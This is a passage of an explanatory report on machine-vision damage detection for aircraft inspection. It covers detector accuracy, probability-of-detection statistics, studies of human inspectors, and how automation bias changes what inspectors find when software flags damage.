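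Colour also affects contrast. Aust and Pons's image-processing program converted every photograph to grey before looking for edges. It worked best when the blade lay on a white background, followed by a yellow one. Shiny silver blades tended to blend into the background. An inspection shop can't change the colour of a customer's aircraft the way it can change the background behind a loose blade.

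Researchers have studied repairs less. J-DDL has 11 categories of damage but none for a sound repair, so the model can learn that a patch is harmless only if its training pictures include unlabelled patches. Otherwise, a patch's sharp outline and extra rows of fasteners are likely to cause a false alarm. Software could avoid many of these false alarms by checking each flag against the aircraft's repair records, if it locates the flag correctly on the aircraft.

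### Rare damage and unfamiliar aircraft

In the MLEAP case, the developers had few pictures to train a detector that they wanted to reach 95% for both accuracy and detection rate. For lightning strikes, they had 28 photographs showing 440 strikes, an average of about 16 per photograph. Strikes in the same photograph share the same paint, light and camera angle, so the collection had little variety for its size. The contractors concluded that it didn't represent the conditions the software would have to work in.

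The researchers used about 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. This left only 11 lightning strikes in the test, of which the detector found 7 (64%). Its average precision was 41%. With so few strikes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. The test is good evidence that the rate is below 95%, but weak evidence for any more exact figure.

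Dents were more plentiful, with 1,225 in 3,659 images. The test used 522 images containing 193 dents, and the average precision for both groups of dents together was 62%. The contractors thought the data reasonably balanced but clearly insufficient. They also tried mathematical methods meant to calculate a limit on how much worse a model can do on new images, but for a network of this size the limits were too loose to guarantee anything.

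The researchers varied how closely a dent detector's boxes had to match the human-drawn ones and found that average precision stayed the same until the required overlap passed 80%. This supports their conclusion that the detector placed its boxes well, but not their conclusion that it identified no damage by mistake. A box on undamaged skin overlaps no real dent, so it counts as a false alarm at every setting, and changing the required overlap can't reveal whether there are any such boxes. At a required overlap of 90%, average precision fell to about 1%, which suggests the boxes were too rough to measure a dent with.

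All of these results come from the YOLOv5 model. According to the report's conclusions, a newer model, YOLOv8, reached about 95% accuracy, close to the target. The report sometimes uses "accuracy" to mean average precision, so the 95% may refer to either measure. Adding altered copies of the training pictures helped less than the team had hoped.

Even when a detector gets 95% of cases right, the contractors recommend that experts examine the remaining errors and decide whether they are acceptable, because in a critical use even 1% may be too many. An airline might accept missed dents if they are all shallow and in the middle of a panel, but it would probably not accept the same number of misses around the doors.

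How testers divide the pictures also affects the score. If they set some aside at random, pictures of the same aircraft can end up in both the training and test sets. The detector is then tested on paint and lighting that it has already learned. A harder and more useful test would keep whole aircraft, or a whole airline's fleet, out of the training data.

Wang and colleagues did something similar with production batches. They trained detectors on blades from one batch and tested them on two others, and average precision fell by 8 to 17 points. If blades made to the same standard can differ this much between batches, a detector trained on one airline's white fuselages would probably work less well on another airline's dark blue ones.

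The researchers' own detector, which keeps adjusting itself during use, recovered much of the loss. Under changed lighting it scored 82%, compared with 68% for the standard detector it was based on. Some rival methods of adjustment made results much worse. One scored 85% on familiar pictures in the second set but only 25% under one of the new conditions, where the weakest standard detector scored 59%.

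The likely reason is that these methods learn from their own flags. When Wang and colleagues selected boxes by confidence alone, only 19% to 35% of them were correct, depending on the set of photographs. Stricter selection raised this to between 48% and 77%. They acknowledge that selection mainly removes false boxes. When conditions change a lot, it can't recover defects that the detector never boxed.

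### Software and people on the same images

People miss damage too, so a detector's errors mean more when people have judged the same images. Aust and Pons made this comparison with 50 practitioners from an engine overhaul company, 18 of whom inspected parts every day. The others were engineers and assembly workers with some experience of inspection. The blades came from the compressor of the V2500, an airliner engine, and the researchers deliberately included many borderline defects that people often miss. The practitioners and the software saw the same still images:

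| Images | Software | Software's score | People's score | Software's time per image | People's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 of removed blades | Image processing | 48.8% | 76.2% | 0.2 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 20 from a borescope | Commercial AI prototype | 47.4% | 63.8% | 0.025 seconds | 21 seconds |

These results are out of date, because the first program didn't use machine learning and the second was a prototype from 2022 or earlier. The comparison is still useful for the kinds of mistakes it recorded.

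Aust and Pons use "accuracy" and "detection" loosely, giving the people's 63.8% as an accuracy in one place and as the share of defects detected in another. The image-processing program's 48.8% is an overall accuracy. It combines a detection rate of 42.2% with false alarms on 27.8% of the sound blades, and these three figures are consistent only if about 78% of the blades were damaged. A program that rejected every blade would therefore have had an accuracy of about 78%, higher than the people's score.

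The borescope score of 47.4% isn't possible with one verdict on each of 20 images, because every score would be a multiple of 5%. It would fit 9 correct answers out of 19. Either way, a single image is worth about five percentage points, so the exact size of the gap between the prototype and the people shouldn't carry much weight.

On the borescope images, the prototype found none of the bent blades, did far worse than people on nicks and dents along the edges, and did about as well as people on tears. The image-processing program found every curled blade tip, while people missed 11% of them, but it did badly on dents in the face of the blade because it was designed to examine edges. Both programs were best at detecting abrupt changes in shape. A bend is smooth, and in a single image it can look like an undamaged blade seen from a slightly different angle.

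The prototype raised false alarms on undamaged blades about half as often as people did. A high threshold for flagging damage could explain this, so the lower rate is not necessarily an advantage. A fairer test would lower the threshold until the software raised as many false alarms as the people did, then compare detection rates. The prototype might still have had the lower detection rate, but the gap would probably have been smaller.

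Both programs gave the same answers when they processed the same images twice, while people agreed with their own earlier verdicts only 82.5% of the time. Consistency is useful, but running the software again on the same images won't find damage it missed the first time, though a second look by a person sometimes will.

Aust and Pons also compared people with a 3D scanner, using 26 real blades. The people, who could hold and feel the blades, scored 84%. The scanner found every defect and rejected no sound blades, but it took 55 seconds per blade, excluding setup, while people took 22. This is a strong result for bends and dents, which the image software did poorly on. However, the test didn't examine how deposits affect the scanner, and this kind of scanner can't go inside an assembled engine.

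### 87 defects against 31

Huang and colleagues compared J-DDL with an experienced inspector. The inspector spent 3.1 hours on a manual inspection and detected 31 defects. J-DDL took 28 minutes, including the time to scan and photograph the aircraft, and detected 87. The researchers conclude that the system improves accuracy as well as speed.

The time saving is large, even if someone then has to review the flags, but Huang and colleagues don't show that accuracy improves. They report no check that the 87 detections were real damage, and they don't say how many of the inspector's 31 defects were among them. J-DDL could have found all 31 and 56 more, or it could have missed ten of them and mistaken a lot of dirt for damage.

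J-DDL's test results give a rough idea of how many of its 87 detections were real. The reported overall precision of 71.3% would make about 62 of them real. That figure is hard to reconcile with the results for each type of damage, since only rivet damage had a precision above 71.3% and the average of the 11 types is about 53%. At 53%, about 46 would be real. If precision on this aircraft was below 36%, J-DDL found less real damage than the inspector did, assuming that all 31 of the inspector's defects were real.

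The two totals may not include the same kinds of marks. An inspector may notice a small scuff and not think it worth recording, while the software reports every mark that scores above its threshold. To find out, someone would have had to take both lists back to the aircraft, examine every place listed, and record which marks were damage and which were beyond limits. There were fewer than 120 places to check, so the extra work would have been modest.

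### Why most flags can be false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false flags on a typical aircraft, because nearly all of the skin is sound. Suppose software divides the photographs of an aircraft into 2,000 tiles, of which 10 show damage. If it flags 90% of the damaged tiles and 2% of the sound ones, it misses 1 damaged tile and gives the inspector about 49 flags. Only 9 of those, or about 18%, are on damaged tiles.

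As with calibrated scores, a test set with a lot of damage makes the software look better than it is. If half of the 2,000 tiles were damaged, the same software would flag 900 damaged tiles and 20 sound ones, so 98% of its flags would be correct.

The inspector's workload depends heavily on the threshold. Here are some invented but plausible results for the same 2,000 tiles, allowing 30 seconds to check each flag:

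| Threshold | Damaged tiles flagged | Damaged tiles missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Time to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 199 | 5% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 40 | 18% | 25 minutes |
| High | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% | 9 minutes |
| Very high | 5 | 5 | 2 | 71% | 4 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds the last damaged tile but adds 80 minutes of checking. The extra time is worthwhile if the tile shows a crack at a door corner, but not if it shows a paint chip. The benefit also depends on the inspector checking the two-hundredth flag as carefully as the first, which is doubtful. The very high threshold has by far the best precision, 71%, which a vendor could advertise, but it misses half of the damage.

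Developers can make the same trade without changing the threshold. Huang and colleagues compared several formulas for measuring the model's errors during training. The standard formula gave J-DDL a detection rate of 67.6% and a precision of 58.8%, while the one they chose gave 64.4% and 71.3%. They present this as an improvement, and by most of their measures it is, but the chosen version misses slightly more damage. If an inspector will check every flag anyway, the standard version may be better.

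The 2% false-alarm rate in the example is also an average. At that rate, the software would show 40 false flags on a clean, undamaged aircraft. On a dirty one, the rate at the medium threshold might be 10%, or about 200 false alarms. The rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of the flags to be real while the software still finds 9 of the 10 damaged tiles. Washing the aircraft first may do more to achieve that than any adjustment to the software.

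## How is the chance of finding a crack measured?

J-DDL, the detector for fighter aircraft, found 59.5% of the cracks in its test photographs. An airline couldn't use that figure to decide how often to inspect a door frame, because it doesn't show how long the missed cracks were. Inspectors may still find a 2 mm crack in time at a later inspection, but an aircraft with an 80 mm crack may already be unsafe. The figure also depends on which cracks the testers collected, because the same detector would find a larger share of long cracks than of short ones. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because it also changes with the number of undamaged places in the test.

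Engineers instead measure the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds damage of a given size under stated conditions.

### Crack growth and the inspection interval

In an approach called damage tolerance, engineers assume that a structure contains cracks and plan inspections to find them before they become dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes inspection programmes as combining damage tolerance with the probability of detection (POD) for specific types of flaws.

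To set an inspection interval, engineers need to know the length at which inspection reliably finds a crack and the critical length, at which the structure can no longer carry the loads it must withstand. The time a crack takes to grow from the first length to the second is the time available for finding it, so at least one inspection, and preferably two or more, has to fall within that time.

Suppose a crack grows by the same small percentage on each flight, taking 12,000 flights to go from 5 mm to 50 mm, the length at which it becomes critical. If inspection is reliable at 5 mm, an interval of 6,000 flights gives two chances to find the crack. If inspection is reliable only at 20 mm, about 4,800 flights remain, and the interval has to drop to 2,400 to give two chances. An airline that kept to 6,000 could miss the crack at 19 mm and not inspect again until after it had become critical.

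### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

To measure POD, testers collect cracks of known length, have people or software inspect them, and record each crack as a hit or a miss. They then fit a curve to the results:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

Here a is the crack length and ln is the natural logarithm. The fitted values of b0 and b1 are those that make the recorded hits and misses most probable. A higher b1 makes the curve steeper, and a higher b0 raises the POD at every length. Doubling the crack length multiplies the odds of a hit (the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss) by 2 to the power b1.

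With lengths in millimetres, b0 = −4 and b1 = 2, the POD is 31% for a 5 mm crack, 65% for a 10 mm crack and 88% for a 20 mm crack. The length at which POD reaches 90%, called a90, is the usual measure of the smallest crack an inspection finds reliably. Since a POD of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, a90 = exp((ln 9 − b0) / b1), which is about 22 mm here.

This a90 is an estimate, and a different set of cracks would have given a different value. Testers also calculate a 95% lower confidence limit for the POD curve. The crack length at which this limit reaches 90% POD is called a90/95. It is longer than a90, especially when the test included few cracks, so an engineer who uses it to set an inspection interval is allowing for the size of the test.

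Other formulas for the curve exist, but AFGROW, a site about crack-growth analysis, calls this one essentially indistinguishable from the lognormal curve that the US Air Force generally uses. The inspection conditions matter much more than the choice of formula. In *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), from the standards organisation ASTM, each result applies to a specific set of examination parameters. For a drone, these would presumably include the camera, distance, lighting, software version and threshold, so a supplier that updates the software can't assume the old curve still applies.

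### Twenty-nine hits in 29 trials

A simpler test checks whether POD is above 90% at a single crack length. The testers prepare 29 cracks of that length, and the inspection passes only if it finds all of them.

If the true POD is exactly 90%, the chance of 29 hits in a row is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. An inspection with a lower POD would pass even less often. Testers therefore say that 29 hits in 29 trials supports a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 cracks, the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

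A test that allows one miss requires 45 hits in 46 trials. At a POD of 90%, the chance of finding all 46 cracks is about 0.8% and the chance of finding exactly 45 is about 4.0%, so the chance of passing is about 4.8%. The testers have to choose between this test and the 29-crack test, which allows no misses, before they start. If they plan for 29 cracks, miss one and then add 17 more, the inspection gets a second chance to pass. This raises the chance of passing at a POD of 90% to 7.2%, so they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

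Good inspections often fail this test. One with a true POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 cracks, so a failure doesn't show that the POD is below 90%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so 29 photographs of one crack don't count as 29 trials. Testing 29 cracks under the same lamp on the same clean panel also provides little evidence of how well the inspection would work on a dirty aircraft.

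### Why false alarms belong beside POD

Software could pass this test by flagging every rivet, so the testers also have to include sound places.

Testers need more sound places than cracks. If the system raises no false alarms on 29 sound places, they can claim with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below 10%. On an aircraft whose photographs make 2,000 tiles, that could still mean nearly 200 false flags. To claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence, they need 299 sound places with no false alarms.

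AFGROW describes setting the threshold to give the desired a90 with an acceptable rate of "extra indications", which can come from noise, insignificant cracks or harmless irregularities. A vendor should therefore report the a90 and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the standard American handbook on this kind of testing, has a separate section on false positives. Its methods also include curves that show the trade-off between noise and detection, according to *mh1823 Algorithms*, Statistical Engineering's page about software for applying those methods.

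### Twelve inspectors and a retired Boeing 737

People's POD varies a lot too. Floyd Spencer's team at Sandia National Laboratories measured it for the FAA in early 1995, with 12 working inspectors from four airlines. Each spent two days on ten tasks, nine of them on a retired Boeing 737 that had made 46,358 flights. The tenth used panels that imitated a riveted skin joint, with cracks of known length starting under the rivet heads.

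On the panels, 11 of the 12 inspectors had an a90 between 0.16 and 0.36 inches (about 4 to 9 mm), and the other had an a90 of 0.91 inches (23 mm). The team measured each crack from the shank of the rivet, so the rivet head hid roughly the first 0.05 inches. In earlier tests on the same panels, a typical eddy-current inspection had an a90 of about 0.10 inches.

The results for four of the inspectors show how little a single number reveals:

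| Inspector | a90 on the panels | False calls at 382 uncracked sites | Flaws found on the aircraft, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 inches | 3 | 34 |
| 6 | 0.19 inches | 40 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.18 inches | 2 | 28 |
| 9 | 0.16 inches | 29 | 10 |

Inspectors 6 and 7 had almost the same a90, but Inspector 6 made 20 times as many false calls. A false call would mostly have wasted time, because the inspectors often wanted an eddy-current check before any repair. Inspector 9 had the best a90 on the panels but found the fewest flaws on the aircraft, while Inspector 2 had by far the worst a90 but tied for the most flaws found.

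Spencer's team thought the panel cracks may not have looked the way Inspector 2 expected. On video, this inspector stopped to examine many of the cracked rivets but dismissed more than half of them. The inspector who did worst on the aircraft disliked uncomfortable positions and tended to look from further away, which the team believed partly explained the poor result.

Most of the inspectors had more trouble searching for cracks than judging them. They paused at only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets, but most inspectors judged the ones they paused at well. Flags could help when an inspector would otherwise pass a crack without stopping to look.

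Crack length explained very little about which flaws the inspectors found on the aircraft itself. All 12 inspectors reported a frame that a crack had cut in two, but only three reported a clearly visible 0.7-inch crack about 5 inches above it. At least one inspector had stopped looking there because the whole frame would need repair anyway. Another crack was at least 8 inches long, but other parts hid most of it. Only five inspectors found it, even though the job card, which contains the inspector's instructions, had a drawing of exactly where to look.

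When the team fitted a single POD curve to flaws from all over the aircraft, the flaw length for 50% detection was 4.5 inches (95% confidence interval 2 to 72 inches). On the panels, it was 0.13 inches (0.12 to 0.14). The team concluded that a POD curve based on length is meaningful only for a specific task under specific conditions. A supplier therefore can't test its software on rivet rows and use the resulting a90 for door frames.

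The aircraft results probably overstate the share of flaws that inspectors find, because most of the 64 flaws were listed only because at least one of the 12 inspectors found them. But manufacturers set the inspection schedule expecting inspectors to find cracks of a certain length, and many of these cracks were shorter, so a low detection rate doesn't by itself mean the schedule was unsafe.

The variation between inspectors also makes it hard to detect an improvement. The median a90 on the panels was 0.258 inches. Spencer's team calculated that a second group of 12 inspectors would need a median below 0.188 inches, a drop of 27%, to count as different even at 90% confidence. A trial of this size would probably fail to detect a 15% reduction in a90, though a tool that achieved it could be worth having.

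### Clean and dirty blades

Surface condition affects people as well as software. In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021) photographed 12 compressor blades, eight damaged and four sound, before and after cleaning. Fifty practitioners from an engine overhaul shop each judged all 24 images while a camera tracked their eyes, for a total of 1,200 observations. They seem to be the same people whom Aust and Pons later compared with software.

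The practitioners judged 86.8% of the clean blades and 66.8% of the dirty ones correctly. Someone who rejected every blade without looking would have scored 66.7%. The practitioners accepted some dirty blades and rejected others, so the similar score doesn't mean they judged them at random. It does show that these figures can't be used as POD, because they combine results for damaged and sound blades and aren't broken down by the size of the damage.

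Deposits can hide damage as well as look like it. Aust and colleagues found no significant difference between clean and dirty blades when the blades were undamaged. If there was no difference at all, the entire drop came from damaged blades, and their detection rate must have fallen by about 30 percentage points.

The researchers also say that detection was over three times more likely on clean blades. That figure is an odds ratio for all correct decisions, including those on undamaged blades. The chance of a correct decision was about 1.3 times as high on clean blades.

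Full-time inspectors were no more accurate than engineers or assembly workers, although they were about one and a half times as fast and searched more systematically. Most of them normally hold the blade and turn it in the light, so working from photographs may have removed much of their advantage. People's confidence didn't predict their accuracy either, so an airline will have to test its staff to find out how well they inspect photographs.

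### Crack-detection software on steel bridges

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted probability of detection (POD) curves to software's results and compared them with published curves for people. They started with 6,163 photographs from routine bridge inspections. In 239 of these, inspectors had marked the bridge in a way that showed the crack's length. They kept all 239 for testing and trained a detector on most of the others.

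The detector's scores didn't vary with crack length in the way the standard method requires, so the researchers couldn't fit a curve directly to them. Instead, they recorded hits and misses at a very low threshold of 0.01, because they considered a missed crack much worse than a false alarm that a person could dismiss. At this setting, the detector missed about 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images.

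One of the human curves comes from a study of bridge inspectors by Campbell and colleagues. The other is a recommendation by DNV GL, a company that sets standards for ships and offshore structures, and rests partly on expert opinion. The three published equations give these values:

| Crack length | Software | People (Campbell) | People (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
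| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 200 mm | 93% | 97% | 83% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |
| **a90** | **117 mm** | **139 mm** | **372 mm** |

The software does better than both human curves up to about 150 mm and falls between them for longer cracks. Campbell's team tested no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so the human advantage at 200 and 300 mm is an extrapolation. Their curve is also doubtful for very short cracks. It uses length instead of the logarithm of length, and it gives a 38% chance of finding a crack of zero length.

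The sharpness of the picture made a large difference. When Kompanets and colleagues added resolution to the equation, doubling the number of pixels per millimetre helped slightly more than doubling the length of the crack. The equation gives the following values of a90:

| Pixels per millimetre | Width of one pixel on the surface | a90 for the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 mm | about 1,390 mm |
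| 1.5 | 0.67 mm | 372 mm |
| 3 | 0.33 mm | 162 mm |
| 17 | 0.06 mm | 20 mm |

The researchers' simulations don't fully support their conclusion that their software outperforms people at every crack length if a suitable camera is within 3 m. In simulated bridges where the average crack was 372 mm long, software at 3 pixels per millimetre missed 4% to 5% of the total crack length, compared with 0.3% to 2.4% for Campbell's curve. Even at 17 pixels per millimetre, the software did slightly worse than Campbell's curve when nearly all of the cracks were long.

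At the 0.2 mm per pixel that Mainblades claims for its aircraft drone, the bridge equation gives an a90 of about 88 mm. That is roughly ten times the a90 of most of the Sandia inspectors, but it can't be used to predict how well a detector would find cracks in aircraft. The Sandia inspectors examined rivets from a few inches away and knew what kind of crack to look for. The bridge detector had never been trained on aircraft skin, where the metal, paint and surroundings of a crack differ from those on a bridge.

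The bridge results may also overstate how well the software finds cracks. A person had already found every crack in the test, so the test didn't measure how well the software detects cracks that inspectors miss. Someone had pointed a camera at the damage, whereas a drone photographs everything on its route. Inspectors had drawn marks beside the cracks and sometimes removed paint at the tips, which may have made the cracks easier to detect. The researchers assigned the remaining photographs to training at random, so the software may have trained on other pictures of the same cracks.

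The people and the software also examined different cracks. If the bridge inspectors in Campbell's study had worse light or cracks that were harder to see, that alone would make the software look better by comparison. The method should transfer to aircraft, but it would need photographs of aircraft cracks of known length, including some that inspectors had missed and another inspection method had found. People would also have to judge the same photographs or inspect the same parts.

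### Missing the same crack twice

An inspection programme usually gives inspectors more than one chance to find a crack. Suppose the POD is 70% for cracks of a certain length. If two inspections are independent, the chance of missing the crack both times is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A third independent inspection reduces it to 2.7%.

Running the software again on the same images finds no new cracks, so it still misses 30% of the cracks. An engineer who counted each run as a new inspection would think the programme much safer than it was. The Department of Defense handbook lists "Repeated inspections improve POD" (probability of detection) as a common misconception.

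New photographs help, but two inspections probably still miss more than 9% of the cracks. A drone that follows the same path in the same hangar photographs each crack from the same angle, often with the same shadow across it. Suppose half of the cracks are easy, with a POD of 95%, and half are hard, with a POD of 45%. The average POD is still 70%, but two inspections miss about 15% of the cracks instead of 9%, and three miss about 8% instead of 2.7%, nearly all of them hard ones.

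People's misses aren't fully independent either. On the Sandia aircraft, inspectors found about 41% of the flaws on average. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and every miss independent, about one of the 64 flaws would have been found by only one inspector, and about one by nine or more. Instead, 13 were found by only one inspector and 13 by nine or more. A second inspector is still likely to find some of what the first missed, but less than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

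Cracks grow between inspections, which makes them easier for the software to find in later pictures. The 5 mm crack in the earlier example would be about 16 mm long after 6,000 flights. Growth doesn't help if the crack lies in deep shadow or under dirt at every visit. Moving the lamp, photographing from another angle or using eddy current testing is more likely to reveal such a crack than repeating the same inspection.

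Testers can measure how much a second inspection adds by photographing the same known cracks on two occasions, running the software on both sets of photographs and counting the cracks it misses both times. When the software misses 30% of the cracks on each occasion, the share missed both times will be close to 9% if its errors are independent and close to 30% if it keeps missing the same cracks.

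## How do software flags change what inspectors find?

A second inspection finds fewer additional cracks than its own detection rate suggests if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. Software flags also change how an inspector who has seen them examines the aircraft, drawing attention to some places and often away from others. The same tool can therefore raise or lower the share of damage the inspector reports, depending on how carefully the inspector checks the unflagged places.

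### A formula for the combined result

The share of damage that an inspector reports when working with flags is

combined detection rate = s × c + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of damage that the software flags, c is the chance that the inspector confirms flagged damage, and u is the chance that the inspector finds unflagged damage.

Suppose an inspector working alone finds 75% of the damage. With software that flags 80% of it, the inspector confirms 95% of the flagged damage and finds half of the rest. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. Now suppose the software flags only 60% of the damage, and the inspector still confirms 95% of that but relies on the software so much that they find only 20% of the rest. The combined rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%, which is ten points lower than without software. A 60% flag rate is realistic, since it is roughly J-DDL's detection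 rate for cracks.

If s is 60%, the inspector has to find at least 45% of the unflagged damage to match the 75% found when working alone. If s is 80%, the flagged damage brings the total to 76%, so the inspector finds slightly more than when working alone even if u is zero.

If the software filters out unflagged pictures, u is zero because nobody sees them. The combined rate then drops from 86% to 76% in the first example and from 65% to 57% in the second.

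An inspector who ignores the flags will probably find less than the usual 75% of unflagged damage, because the damage that software misses tends to be hard for people to see too. Suppose an aircraft fleet has 200 damaged places, half of them easy to see and half hard. The inspector alone finds 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, which averages 75%. The software flags 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, which averages 80%. It leaves 5 easy places and 35 hard ones unflagged, and an inspector who searches as carefully as ever will find about 24 of those 40. So u is 60% even if the flags don't affect the inspector's attention.

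Hard damage can also lower c, as when inspectors dismissed the indication on the fan blade from United flight 1175 as paint.

### When the flag is in the right place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments at the Technical University of Dresden that supply values for both c and u. Participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, and had five seconds per picture to decide whether one of the bars was faulty. Before each picture, a message showed whether an AI had classed the mould as faulty or okay. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the AI's verdicts and placed the boxes themselves to control how often the aid was wrong.

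Thirty people took part in each experiment. The second was the harder one. It used only fractures, which participants in the first experiment had missed more than any other fault, and it removed the natural variation in lighting by copying one bar to all 81 positions. Each person saw 150 pictures with boxes available and 150 without, and 100 pictures in each set contained a fault. These are the results for the faulty moulds:

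| What the aid did | Pictures per set | Faults missed with the message only | Faults missed with the message and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the mould faulty, box on the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Called the mould faulty, box on a sound bar | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Called the mould okay, no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% |

A correctly placed box almost eliminated misses. It also cut the average time to answer from 3.2 seconds to 1.2, since people no longer had to search the mould. In the formula, s was 70%, c was 98% and u was about 48%, which gives a combined rate of 83%. The same people found 66% of the faults with the message only. The boxes helped this much even though the aid was wrong about 30% of the pictures.

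In the first experiment, which mixed easy and hard faults, the boxes raised the combined rate from about 80% to 89%. The experiment also included pictures without any aid. People made fewer errors with boxes than without aid, but the message alone made no measurable difference. Knowing that a picture contains damage doesn't save much searching if the inspector doesn't know where the damage is.

This is encouraging for aircraft inspection, because most of the Sandia inspectors also had more trouble searching than judging. But any mark on the chocolate counted as a fault, so a participant who looked at the right bar had almost nothing left to decide. An aircraft inspector who looks at a flagged line still has to tell a crack from a scratch or a hair, so c will probably be lower than 98%.

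### Damage outside the box

The boxes did harm when they marked a sound bar and the fault was somewhere else. People missed 54% of these faults, compared with 29% when they had only the message. Eye tracking showed that they spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, down from 2.6 seconds without boxes, and looked at the fault in 54% of the pictures, down from 75%. Few skipped the search entirely. Most checked the box, saw a sound bar, looked around for a while and decided that the AI had made a mistake.

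This comparison makes the misplaced box look somewhat worse than it was. The people without boxes had an advantage in these pictures, because they saw a correct message that the mould was faulty and nothing that contradicted it. With boxes available, people missed about half of the faults that the aid hadn't marked, whether the box was in the wrong place (54%) or there was no box at all (51%).

In an aircraft inspection, a misplaced box would flag a stain in a photograph that also shows an unflagged crack. This will sometimes happen when there are thousands of false flags across a fleet.

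The shape of a flag may affect how strongly it holds attention. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on X-ray images in which readers found more tumours inside a closed circle than inside a broken one, but fewer outside it. Making flags more prominent may therefore lead inspectors to miss more damage elsewhere in the image.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In inspection, an error of omission is missing damage that the software did not flag, and an error of commission is accepting a false flag as damage.

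### Professional screeners and the wrong alarm

Most of the Dresden participants were students, so it is fair to ask whether professionals would do better. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 certified airport security screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners examined 534 X-ray images of cabin bags, with 15 seconds for each. Of these, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around 48 of the bombs. It also drew 32 frames where there was no bomb, and the placing of these wrong frames differed between three groups of screeners:

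- In one group, all 32 were on bags with nothing prohibited in them.
- In another, all 32 were on bags that had a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image.
- In the mixed group, half were on harmless bags and half on bags with a gun or a knife.

Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower when wrong frames appeared on bags with weapons. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent. The detector was only supposed to find explosives, so not flagging the knives wasn't an error. An aircraft inspector using a detector for dents and lightning strikes, like the Airbus one in the MLEAP project, would be in the same position whenever it flagged a stain in a photograph that also showed a crack.

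An average drop of 8 points may understate the effect of a single wrong frame. In the group where every wrong frame was on a bag with a weapon, only 16 of the 32 knife images had a wrong frame. If detection in the other 16 was unaffected, the drop in the images with a wrong frame was about 16 points. This explanation fits the mixed group less well, because its screeners found about as few knives even though only eight of its knife images had a wrong frame. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners adapt more easily to an aid that makes one consistent kind of error. A screener in the first group could learn that a wrong alarm meant there was something else in the bag. Chance may also account for part of the difference, because the groups consisted of different people, about 33 in each.

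Screeners rated their trust in the detector at only about 3 out of 7, with little difference among the three groups, but this low trust didn't protect them. All three groups had the detector throughout, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have found more knives without it.

Screeners did much better with bombs, finding 90% to 93% of them, depending on the group, although the detector had framed only 75%. Even if they confirmed every framed bomb, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the unframed ones themselves. Trained people can evidently keep searching for a target they know well when the aid sometimes misses it.

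### Checking a finished list

Marija Bertović's work comes closest to aircraft inspection, because her participants were learning non-destructive testing, which includes eddy-current and ultrasonic inspection. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), she gave 70 trainees seven eddy-current images of a weld, along with a report that supposedly came from an automated aid. The images contained 36 signs of defects, and the trainees had to check that the report listed all of them and gave their sizes correctly. Bertović had planted seven errors in the report: three missed defects, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

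On average, the 68 trainees whose results she analysed accepted 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two wrong sizes and 1.07 of the two false alarms. That is 3.8 of the seven errors, slightly more than the "almost half" in her summary. Every trainee accepted at least one error. Screen recordings showed that the trainees who accepted more of the misses had zoomed in on fewer of the marks and measured fewer.

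Bertović told half of the trainees that the aid was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct. This made no difference to how they rated the aid, so she didn't pursue its effect on their performance. Seeing the aid make a mistake seems to have mattered more. Trainees who noticed an error early in the task accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, compared with 4.1 for those who noticed their first later. This doesn't prove that the early discovery made them more careful, because careful people are also likely to notice an error sooner.

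The trainees had no experience of evaluating this kind of data, and no comparison group did the same task without the aid, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the three missed defects they would have found by themselves. The aid found 33 of the 36 defects, and the trainees kept about 99% of those and found 42% of the rest. With these figures, the formula gives a combined rate of 94%, the same as Bertović measured.

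The values from the three studies can be compared directly:

| Experiment | Flagged by the aid (s) | Flagged and confirmed (c) | Unflagged but found (u) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, mixed faults | 70% | 95% | 73% | 89% |
| Müller and colleagues, hard faults | 70% | 98% | 48% | 83% |
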